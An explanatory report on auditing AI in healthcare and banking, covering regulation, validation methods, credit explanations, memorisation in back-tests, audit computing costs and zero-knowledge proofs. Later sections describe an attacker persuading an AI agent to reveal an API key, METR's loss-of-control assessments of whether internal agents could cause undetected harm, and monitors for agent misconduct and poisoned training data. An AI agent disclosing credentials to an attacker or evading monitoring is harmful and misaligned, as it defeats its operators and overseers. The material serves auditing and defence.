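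The FDA has no settled policy yet for devices built on generative AI. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed framework as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A dosing assistant that advises a nurse would therefore rank below one that places the order itself. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. It had not yet turned them into policy when Reuter (2026) surveyed them in early November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

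The government is withdrawing a rule that gave hospitals some outside-the-box access. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of federally certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool in it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the subjects they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performed in validation. A HIMSS fact sheet on the rule (2024) adds the tool's output and the uses it is unsuitable for.

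In October 2026 the health department's technology office, ONC, finalised a rule that removes the requirement for these "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it still removed the model card requirement. The rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The disclosure requirement was therefore formally still in force in early December.

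When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Model cards are more useful to auditors than to doctors, few of whom may well open one during a shift. Obermeyer and colleagues might have learned from a card at the outset that the care-management program's output was a predicted cost. A card for the sepsis program would have contained Epic's own performance figures, but an auditor would have had to test them, since the program fell short of them in Michigan. Without the rule, a hospital can still require a supplier to disclose the same facts by contract.

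### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a company in Utah, began a state-authorised pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Leib (2026) describes the company's plan for supervision in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*:

| Stage | Physicians' review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
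| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These limits are loose for groups this small. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be almost 3%, and if the physicians agree with Nolla in 95 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. That uncertainty is reasonable to accept for acne, because the treatments are well understood and mistakes are rarely serious.

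The agreement figure also depends on whether physicians see the AI's prescription first, because they may then approve something they wouldn't have chosen. An auditor could have some physicians prescribe from the same scans and questionnaires without seeing the AI's choice, and also measure how often two physicians agree with each other. If they agree only 85% of the time when working alone, 95% agreement with the AI suggests that reviewers are deferring to it. Neither check can detect what a patient left out. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and a physician reading a questionnaire that omits a pregnancy will make the same mistake as the AI.

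In the last stage, the monthly 10% sample will miss most errors. If five of a month's prescriptions are unsuitable, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them. The review of side effects will catch some of the errors the sample misses, but a cream that doesn't work may never prompt a complaint.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, allows the company to give patient data to state-vetted auditors so that they can validate its results. Data about individuals must have identifying details removed first. This protects patients, but it may stop an auditor from matching a prescription to a later visit to another doctor, where a side effect might appear. The contract also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service, and states that Utah doesn't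 endorse the technology.

Independent review matters because companies otherwise supply the evidence about themselves. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the results for the first five months came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started its own review.

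### A trial of the dosing assistant

The hospital could run a proper trial of its assistant. It would pick half of its wards at random to use the assistant for six months, leave the other half with the printed drug guide, and count the wrong doses that patients receive on each. The trial would take in nurses' omissions and overrides as well as the model's errors. It would settle some of the five claims much better than others:

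| Claim | What the trial can settle | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | How often patients get wrong doses when nurses use this version | Conversation logs, to separate the assistant's errors from nurses' decisions |
| Equal treatment | Gaps between patient groups that are large enough to compare | Dose records that are equally complete for every group |
| No hidden flaw | Very little | Training data, weights and targeted searches |
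| Cause of one answer | Nothing | The instructions, retrieved passages and model version for that answer |
| Compliance with a rule | Only whether results meet a required standard | Nurses' screens, update plans and other documents |

The trial compares the assistant with the printed guide, so a good result doesn't prove the hospital's claim that the assistant approves fewer than one in a thousand forbidden doses. The assistant might approve one in 300 and still be safer than a nurse using the guide. The comparison is more useful than the absolute rate for deciding whether to keep using the assistant.

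Whether the assistant appears to treat patients equally depends on what the hospital counts, as it did in the care-management audit. If the hospital counts only the wrong doses that staff report, and staff report a smaller share of them for patients who speak little English, the assistant could look fair while harming those patients more. The hospital could avoid this by taking doses and times from every patient's medication chart, provided nurses fill in the charts equally well for everyone.

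The hospital should also have the supplier keep the model unchanged for the six months. If the supplier replaces it in month four, the results will come from two versions, and the hospital will need the supplier's records to work out which patients each version affected.

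## What do financial uses require an auditor to see?

A bank may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its results are therefore less informative than those of a hospital, which can count wrong doses over a six-month trial. In 2011, American bank supervisors advised banks to examine how a model was built as well as how well it had predicted outcomes.

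### How a bank validates a model

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The guidance covers models that turn data into numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It calls checking these models "validation" and divides it into three parts.

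The first is an evaluation of conceptual soundness. Validators read the developers' documents and ask why the model uses the facts it does, what assumptions it is built on, and whether the data used to build it represent the bank's customers. They compare the design with alternatives, change inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and try extreme values to find where the model fails. If a lender trained its model on homeowners in their fifties and now uses it for students, validators can spot the mismatch before any students default.

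Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the input data are still accurate, that only approved people can change the code, and that every change is logged. They compare the model's output with that of other models. They also study overrides, cases in which an employee reverses the model's decision. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model would have rejected, and 3% of them default, the same share as among applicants the model approved. Either the model is rejecting good customers or the officers are skilled at picking them out.

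Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank runs the model on data from a past period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default and 90 defaulted instead of the expected 50, its estimates were too low.

Back-testing a loan model leaves out everyone the bank refused. A bank that approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants doesn't learn whether the other 4,000 would have repaid. It could lend to a random 200 of those 4,000 and count the defaults, but it might lose money. Loans can also take years to go bad, and a supplier could replace a language model several times before the first five-year loan matures. The 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures for models with long horizons, alongside the full back-test. For example, the bank might count payments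 missed in the first three months.

Validation uses documents, data, code controls and records of employees' decisions, and access to most of these is outside-the-box access. Outcomes analysis supports claims about the error rate. The other two parts of validation are more useful for identifying the causes of errors, and for finding weaknesses that did not show up with past customers.

The people who validate a model should be independent of those who built it and should have enough influence to get it changed. The agencies call this combination "effective challenge". Validators may work for the bank, so validation is not necessarily a third-party audit. The bank's internal auditors check whether the validators did their job.

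### When the supplier keeps secrets

Banks bought models from outside suppliers long before they bought access to chatbots. Under the 2011 guidance, they should apply the same principles to these models as to those they build themselves. The supplier should provide test results, evidence of how it developed the product, and a statement of the product's limits. The bank should find out what data the supplier used and whether those data represent the bank's situation, then keep checking the model's performance against the bank's own results.

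The agencies accepted that a supplier might not reveal its code. They wrote that the bank may then have to rely more on changing the inputs and on comparing the model with others. Both methods test the model's outputs, so a bank that can't see the code must still validate the model, using a different mix of evidence.

Our bank could partly follow this advice with a commercial language model. It could run 1,000 old applications through a second model and have loan officers read the 80 on which the two models disagree. Agreement on the other 920 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. The agencies likewise warned that a matching benchmark can give false comfort. It is also hard to say whether trillions of words of general text "represent" a bank's loan applicants, so the bank can sensibly ask that question only about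 the examples used to fine-tune the model for lending.

### The 2026 guidance and what it leaves out

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance from the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

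The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the three parts of validation but is less demanding. The 2011 version called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the timing can now vary with the model. For some models, measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. Banks should still try to understand a supplier's design and development data, though the agencies acknowledge that the supplier might withhold both its code and its data.

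The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's version of the earlier guidance generally exempted only banks with under $1 billion (FDIC, 2024). Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, describing them as new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. Even without the footnote, a language model would not fit the guidance's definition of a model well, because that definition relies on "quantitative estimates" and a language model used to check loans may give its verdict in words.

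The agencies said in April that they would ask banks and others for information about AI. In June, examiners were questioning banks about their use of AI but had not yet prescribed anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, and explicitly includes credit decisions. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. It advises examiners to focus on the consequences of a failure rather than technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the suggested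 evidence, which includes a record of what the system may do and which data it may access, and monitoring of rare harmful events as well as average performance. The firm also notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards.

State agencies, not the OCC, supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published a list in September of questions examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request. Validators at a large American bank therefore have detailed, optional guidance for a conventional loan-default model, but only this list for a language model that reads the same loan application.

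### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk, in effect since May 2024, cover models with qualitative as well as numerical output, so they can apply to a language model that returns "refuse". The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and they call for independent validation. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI, including firms' duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers. In January 2026, a committee of MPs criticised British authorities for taking a wait-and-see approach.

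The EU regulates some uses of AI as well as the banks themselves. Its AI Act classes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. A system that assesses only companies, like Erste Bank's prototype, isn't high-risk on that ground. Banking supervisors also have their own expectations. In 2025, the European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide on the models banks use to calculate capital.

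British and EU supervisors both hold a bank responsible for a model it bought. EU law specifies records that should exist for every high-risk system, while in Britain the records available to an auditor depend more on how the bank chose to meet broader duties. Supervisors are also looking beyond accuracy. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are examining whether banks could recover from a serious disruption involving AI agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

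### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant refused by an American lender is entitled to the specific, principal reasons, whatever technology the lender used. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that the lender can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if that wasn't the factor it used. Venable (2023) gives an example from the regulation, in which a lender that considered only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score isn't enough either, according to a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023).

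A 2022 CFPB circular had already applied the duty to complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, a lender can't excuse missing reasons by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the 2022 circular's withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the withdrawn documents.

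The bureau withdrew its explanation of the duty, but the duty still applies because the Act and Regulation B did not change. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau as describing the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. An auditor should therefore still test the bank's stated reasons against the regulation, even though the circulars were withdrawn.

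Older credit-scoring systems add up points for each factor, so an auditor can easily find exactly how much each one contributed by changing one at a time. The official commentary on Regulation B describes a similar shortcut, in which the lender finds the factors where the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed.

This breaks down when factors interact. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. An applicant has a gap in employment, high debts and a short time at her current address. The auditor changes these facts and reads the new estimates:

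| Change to the application | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | Refuse |
| Gap filled | 31% | Refuse |
| Debts lowered | 29% | Refuse |
| Longer at address | 28% | Refuse |
| Gap filled, longer at address | 26% | Refuse |
| Debts lowered, longer at address | 24% | Refuse |
| Gap filled, debts lowered | 13% | Approve |
| All three | 8% | Approve |

The address made no difference to the decision, because the applicant would have been approved at the same address if she'd had steady work and lower debts. But it looks most important when the auditor changes one fact at a time. Changing the address lowers the estimated risk by 5 points, compared with 4 for the debts and 2 for the employment gap. In this model, either the debts or the gap alone raises the risk steeply and the second adds little, so removing only one leaves most of the added risk in place. A letter naming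 the address as the principal reason would mislead her.

SHAP values, which average each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes, assign 11 points to the debts, 9 to the gap and 5 to the address. This ranking is sensible here, but the averages don't show that the applicant had to fix both problems, so the auditor should also report the combination of changes that succeeded.

The opposite pattern, in which the model refuses only people who have both a gap and high debts, is less misleading. Fixing either one would produce an approval, so changing one input at a time would show both reasons. The 2011 guidance addressed the general problem by recommending that banks vary several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions.

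The three single changes lower the risk by 11 points in total, but making all three at once lowers it by 25, so some of the factors must interact. An auditor who sees only decisions cannot detect this from the single changes, because all three end in refusal. That auditor would next try every pair of the application's 40 fields and then, if no pair changes the decision, 9,880 sets of three. The bank can spare the auditor much of this work by providing the risk estimates and its lending rules.

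The altered applications also have to make sense. If the auditor lowers the debts but leaves the monthly repayments unchanged, the contradiction may affect a language model's answer.

European law gives applicants a related right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The loan example suggests that, to do this honestly, the company has to consider combinations of changes.

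### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a software developer complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. Others reported similar gaps. The case shows what a regulator needed to test a claim of equal treatment, though it isn't evidence of how a language model would behave, because Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, set the limits with a conventional underwriting system.

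New York's Department of Financial Services obtained underwriting data on nearly 400,000 people in the state who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It also read thousands of pages of records from the bank and Apple, and interviewed witnesses from both companies and customers who had complained. In March 2021 it reported that it found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or as an effect of the bank's decisions. Differences in credit scores, debts, income and payment history explained the limits that people had complained about. The department criticised the companies' customer service and transparency.

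The complaints couldn't have settled the matter either way. Couples with similar limits had no reason to post about them, so the public saw the most striking gaps. Spouses who share a house and a bank account can also have very different credit histories, for instance if only one has ever held a loan in their own name. The regulator could make a fair comparison because it had the files of people who hadn't complained.

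Its conclusion supports the specific claim that the bank gave men and women with similar credit records similar terms. Women could still have received less credit on average if their records were weaker. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on why the records differ, which the lender's files may not show.

To repeat the inquiry for a lender that uses a language model, the regulator would need more records. A fixed scoring formula gives the same limit each time it processes the same file. For a language model, the regulator would also need the model version and instructions used for each decision, since a change to either partway through could make it look as if two similar applicants were treated unequally. The regulator could also submit paired applications to test the current system directly.

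### Forecasts of a past the model remembers

An investment firm usually tests whether a model can predict share prices by trying it on the past. The firm gives the model the news from one month in 2019, asks whether the market will rise in the next, and repeats this for other months. An auditor therefore has reason to ask about the model's training data, which may include what the market did next.

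In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a language model for past values of economic indicators, stock indices and share returns, and tested its memory of news headlines and companies' conference calls. It recalled some figures from before its training cut-off exactly, though its recall varied with the date and the type of data. It couldn't recall figures from after the cut-off. Even when the model was told to use only information available at the time, its "forecasts" were as accurate as recall. Hiding a company's name didn't reliably prevent recall either, because the model could often identify the company from small clues.

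A model's memory of events other than price changes can also affect its answers. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) had a model read companies' earnings calls from late 2019 and predict the risks ahead, and some of its answers mentioned Covid-19.

Memorizing even a few past market outcomes can make a model look skilled at forecasting. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill but has memorized the direction of the market in 30 of 100 past months. It gets those 30 right and about half of the remaining 70, for a total of about 65. Someone tossing a coin would do that well only about 0.2% of the time, so the firm would probably conclude that the model has skill. On months after the model's training cut-off, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

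A model's memory of past returns doesn't always improve its back-test results, however. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tested a strategy that traded on a model's reading of news headlines. Within the model's training period, the strategy earned more when they removed company names from the headlines. They infer that the model's general knowledge of well-known companies distorted its reading of the headlines, and that this lowered profits more than any memory of later returns raised them. An auditor therefore can't correct a back-test from the training period by subtracting a fixed amount for memory.

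A bank can't run a proper back-test without knowing the model's training cut-off date, because the model may have already seen the outcomes of events before that date. The developer's published date may not be enough, since fine-tuning may have added later material and a web page dated 2019 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2022. A search tool attached to the model can also fetch later news during the test. The auditor should ask for the latest date of the data used at each stage of training, and either switch off the search tool or restrict it to documents that predate the events being tested.

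Even with a reliable date, clean evidence builds up slowly. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses at random, the auditor needs about 600 independent forecasts. At one market forecast a month, that takes 50 years. Forecasting hundreds of shares at once is faster, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so 600 forecasts for the same month provide much less evidence than 600 independent ones. The auditor also has to start again with each new model. The alternative is to test a model trained only on text from before the test period, which requires control over the training data, or at least a developer who can prove what they contained.

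An auditor without access to the training data can test for contamination by asking the model for closing prices on random dates. Correct answers prove contamination, but wrong answers don't rule it out, because a model may have learned that a company collapsed without being able to reproduce its share price.

### Answers to consumers' money questions

An auditor can learn much more from the answers alone when a chatbot explains savings accounts or tax allowances than when a system assesses loans. The facts are public, and an expert can check an answer within minutes, whereas a loan can take years to mature.

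In 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and had experts rate the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, and ChatGPT scored 64%. One question was how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account, although the allowance was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave advice without pointing out the mistake, so a customer who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

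The experts also rated qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong. The test is too small to give an error rate for financial questions. Its forty questions cover five subjects, an average of eight each, and a tool that answered eight financial questions correctly could still have a true error rate of 31%.

The ISA question is a good model for a larger test because it contains a false assumption, as customers' questions often do. A short program could generate several hundred questions like it, as it could for questions about doses. Half of the test questions should contain no false assumption, because otherwise an assistant that objects to every question would pass.

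The answer key needs dates because British tax allowances can change when the tax year begins on 6 April, and a model whose training ended before a change may keep giving the old figure unless its document search supplies the new one.

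## What does inspection cost in computing?

The objection that inspection takes too much computing holds for some audits but not others. Running a few hundred generated questions about tax allowances takes almost no computing, while measuring how every document in a model's training data affected one wrong answer can take as much as training the model did.

### Counting operations

A developer might train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 140 billion per token.

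Training takes about three times as many. After running the model on a token, the software works backwards through the layers. For each weight, it does one multiplication and one addition to pass the error back to the previous layer, and another of each to work out how the weight should change. Together with the first two, that makes six operations per weight. For a model with *N* weights:

running it on *T* tokens ≈ 2*NT* operations

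training it on *D* tokens ≈ 6*ND* operations

If an auditor asks 10,000 questions five times each and the answers average 3,000 tokens, the model generates 150 million tokens, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the model took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 300,000 times as many.

These formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. In a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, this adds only about 3% for a 3,000-token answer. But once about 53,000 tokens come before the current one, it doubles the computation needed to process that token, so the formulas underestimate the computation needed to read very long records. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* should count only the weights used.

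To convert operations into money, assume that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Both are round figures for illustration. Training then costs almost $9 million, and the audit methods compare as follows:

| Method and amount of work | Claim it helps test | Operations | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record activations for a lie detector: 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens | No hidden flaw | 4 × 10¹⁷ | Under $1 |
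| Estimate the influence of 10,000 chosen documents of 1,000 tokens | Cause of an answer | 4 × 10¹⁸ | $6 |
| Fine-tune on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, three times over | No hidden flaw | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $9 |
| Gradient search on one 200-token question: 500 rounds of 500 trials | No hidden flaw | 7 × 10¹⁸ | $10 |
| Output test: 50,000 answers of 3,000 tokens | Error rate, equal treatment | 2 × 10¹⁹ | $30 |
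| Prepare all training data for search by meaning, using a model with 100 million weights | No hidden flaw | 3 × 10²¹ | $4,200 |
| Estimate the influence of all training data | Cause of an answer | 6 × 10²⁴ | $9 million |

Four of the methods that need the weights take less computing than the output test, so computing is a poor reason to refuse white-box access. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained had at most 30,000 weights, so almost all the computing goes into running the audited model. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The example model's weights fill about 140 gigabytes, and retraining all of them takes over a terabyte, which is more than a dozen 80-gigabyte chips can hold. But the auditor needs those chips for only a few hours.

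More access can also reduce the computing an auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to words can make test results less variable. Suppose the bank's model answers "approve" or "refuse" without reasoning first, and gives "approve" a probability of 0.3. An auditor who can see that probability needs one query, while one who sees only decisions would have to repeat the query 100 times to estimate it to within about 9 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries can partly replace access in this way for some audits, but someone has to pay for them.

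### Cheaper ways to trace an answer

The last row of the table takes so much computation because a naive influence calculation computes a gradient for every document, which repeats the work of training. Storing the gradients to reuse for later questions is also impractical. If each document has 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion gradients of 70 billion numbers each, which would fill about two billion terabytes.

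One shortcut is to compress each gradient, for example to 4,096 numbers, by combining its entries at random. At that size, the whole collection fits in about 123 terabytes. The developer still has to process all the training data once, but can then trace each new answer with very little computation.

The compression loses weak effects. Suppose software scores how closely the gradient of a document matches that of the answer, from −1 to 1. Compressing each gradient to *k* numbers adds a random error of about 1/√*k* to each score, or 0.016 for 4,096 numbers. Among 15 billion documents, the highest-scoring unrelated one would reach about 0.1 by chance, and about ten million unrelated documents would score above 0.05. A document with a true score of 0.05 would therefore be hard to distinguish from them. Halving the error takes four times as much storage.

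Another shortcut is to estimate influence for a random sample of the training data. This works well for broad questions, such as whether forum posts or research abstracts contributed more to the assistant's dosing advice, but badly for rare documents. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, the auditor must sample 1.2% of the data, which costs about $105,000 in chip rent.

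The auditor could also run the calculation on a smaller model trained on the same data. A model with one billion weights would need a seventieth of the computing. But the smaller model may have learned different things from that data, so the auditor should treat its results as leads to check on the full model.

The approach that takes the least computing is still to search first and estimate influence only for what the search finds, as in the second row of the table. For this model, an index for finding exact phrases would take six bytes for each of the 15 trillion tokens, or 90 terabytes, in addition to the text itself. Searching the index requires no specialised chips, but it can miss documents whose subject seems unrelated to the answer.

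Another weakness of all these estimates is that they measure how a small training step on a document would change the finished model, but the developer may have trained on that document near the start, when the weights were very different. An auditor who needs firm evidence of the cause has to retrain the model without the suspect documents. Repeating only the last stage of training may be affordable, but if the documents entered at the start, the auditor has to pay for a full training run.

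### What evaluations cost in practice

An auditor who buys answers from the developer pays the developer's price per token. The output test uses 150 million tokens, so at $10 per million it would cost $1,500. Marking the answers would cost far more. At a minute each, 50,000 answers take 833 hours to mark, which would cost $125,000 at $150 an hour.

The $150 is the hourly rate that METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assumed for skilled programmers in an experiment with AI agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with permission to spend up to $10,000 on computing. The agents contributed little. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement, though it stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

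Agents are more expensive to test than chatbots because they take many steps and may reread their whole history at each one. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it writes or receives 200,000 tokens but reads about 20 million. At a dollar per million tokens read, one attempt costs $20, and five attempts at each of 500 tasks cost $50,000. Developers can reduce this cost by storing and reusing the results of earlier calculations.

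A theft from an evaluator shows how much computing evaluations can use. METR (2026) reported that an attacker persuaded an AI agent in one of its systems to reveal the key to an account with a model developer. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice, partly because it was accustomed to heavy usage and to the spurious error messages that come with large evaluations of unreleased models.

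A full assessment costs more than the computing it uses. METR (2024) proposed a procedure for testing whether a model could act dangerously on its own, which it aimed to make doable by a small team in about a month for a few million dollars. METR called this relatively cheap compared with training the most advanced models. It would be less cheap compared with training the 70-billion-weight model, which cost $9 million in chip rent. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work.

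### Reading what a company's agents did

Some assessments cover what models did inside the company before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides such an assessment into three parts. The first covers incidents inside the company and whether training may have hidden evidence of worse behaviour. The second covers whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

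An outsider can't answer these questions by testing a public product. For a pilot assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Searching the full record of agents' work for misconduct could take a lot of computing. Suppose an AI auditor with 70 billion weights has to read 400 million tokens a minute. That is equivalent to running almost three of the output tests every minute, and would require about 2,300 of the example chips. In four weeks the auditor would read 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than its own training data, using about a third of the computing needed to train it. At a dollar per million tokens, this would cost $576,000 a day.

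A small model could read everything first and pass anything suspicious to a large one. If the small model has one billion weights and forwards 1% of the text, the computing falls to about 2.4% of the original amount. But if the small model flags 80% of the misconduct and the large one recognises 90% of what it receives, the two together find only 72%.

The bank's records are far smaller. If it checks 1,000 applications a day against 36 rules, and each check uses 10,000 tokens, its system produces 360 million tokens daily. At the same price per token, a model could read all of them for $360 a day. The bank therefore has little excuse for reviewing only a sample, at least for a first pass.

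### Proofs that keep the weights secret

If an auditor sees only answers, a bank can mislead them by swapping in a fairer model's decisions during the audit. Cryptography can rule this out without showing the auditor the model's weights. The bank, or its supplier, first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it calculated the answer correctly from those weights, again without revealing them.

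These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer reports that grid *A* times grid *B* equals grid *C*. An auditor can choose a random list of numbers *r* and compare

*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*

If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For grids with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 1/2,700 as much work as multiplying them. A zero-knowledge proof uses similar random checks, but on values that the developer has committed to and keeps hidden. Because the developer commits to the values first, it can't choose them to suit the check.

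Checking a proof may take little computing, but producing one takes a lot. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM can prove an answer from a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and that the proof takes up about 200 kilobytes. The example chip would need about an eighth of a second to run the model on a 2,000-token text, so producing the proof could take up to 7,000 times as long. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by the model's layers, which in principle lets several machines work on one answer at the same time.

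If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one answer from the 70-billion-weight model would take up to 81 minutes. Proving all 50,000 answers in the output test could take one machine nearly eight years, but proving 300 chosen at random would take at most 17 days. By the rule of three, 300 valid proofs would show that the developer had substituted less than about 1% of the answers. The auditor must choose the 300 only after receiving all the answers, or the developer could avoid substituting just those.

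The proof shows only that some set of secret weights, run through the stated design, produces the answer. The answer can still be wrong or unfair. To connect the proof to an earlier audit, the auditor must check that the commitment matches the weights examined in that audit. The proof must also cover the standing instructions and the retrieved passages, or the bank could change those instead of the weights.

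Hiding the weights also doesn't hide the auditor's questions from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation has to protect both sides, because evaluators need to keep their test questions secret. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools in general probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at large scale.

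Proving that a developer trained a model on stated data is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) tests a method using the dimensions of 14 model designs with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers timed each operation separately on artificial numbers, for a single text of 512 tokens, and added up the times for each design. They didn't prove a complete training run of a 13-billion-weight model. The developer has to commit to the released weights only once, but to the activations again for each audit.

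Training on 15 trillion tokens involves about 29 billion texts of roughly 500 tokens each. Even if proving the training on each text took only one second, a single machine would need more than 900 years. The proofs would also show only that the developer used the data it committed to, so an auditor looking for false medical claims would still have to search that data.

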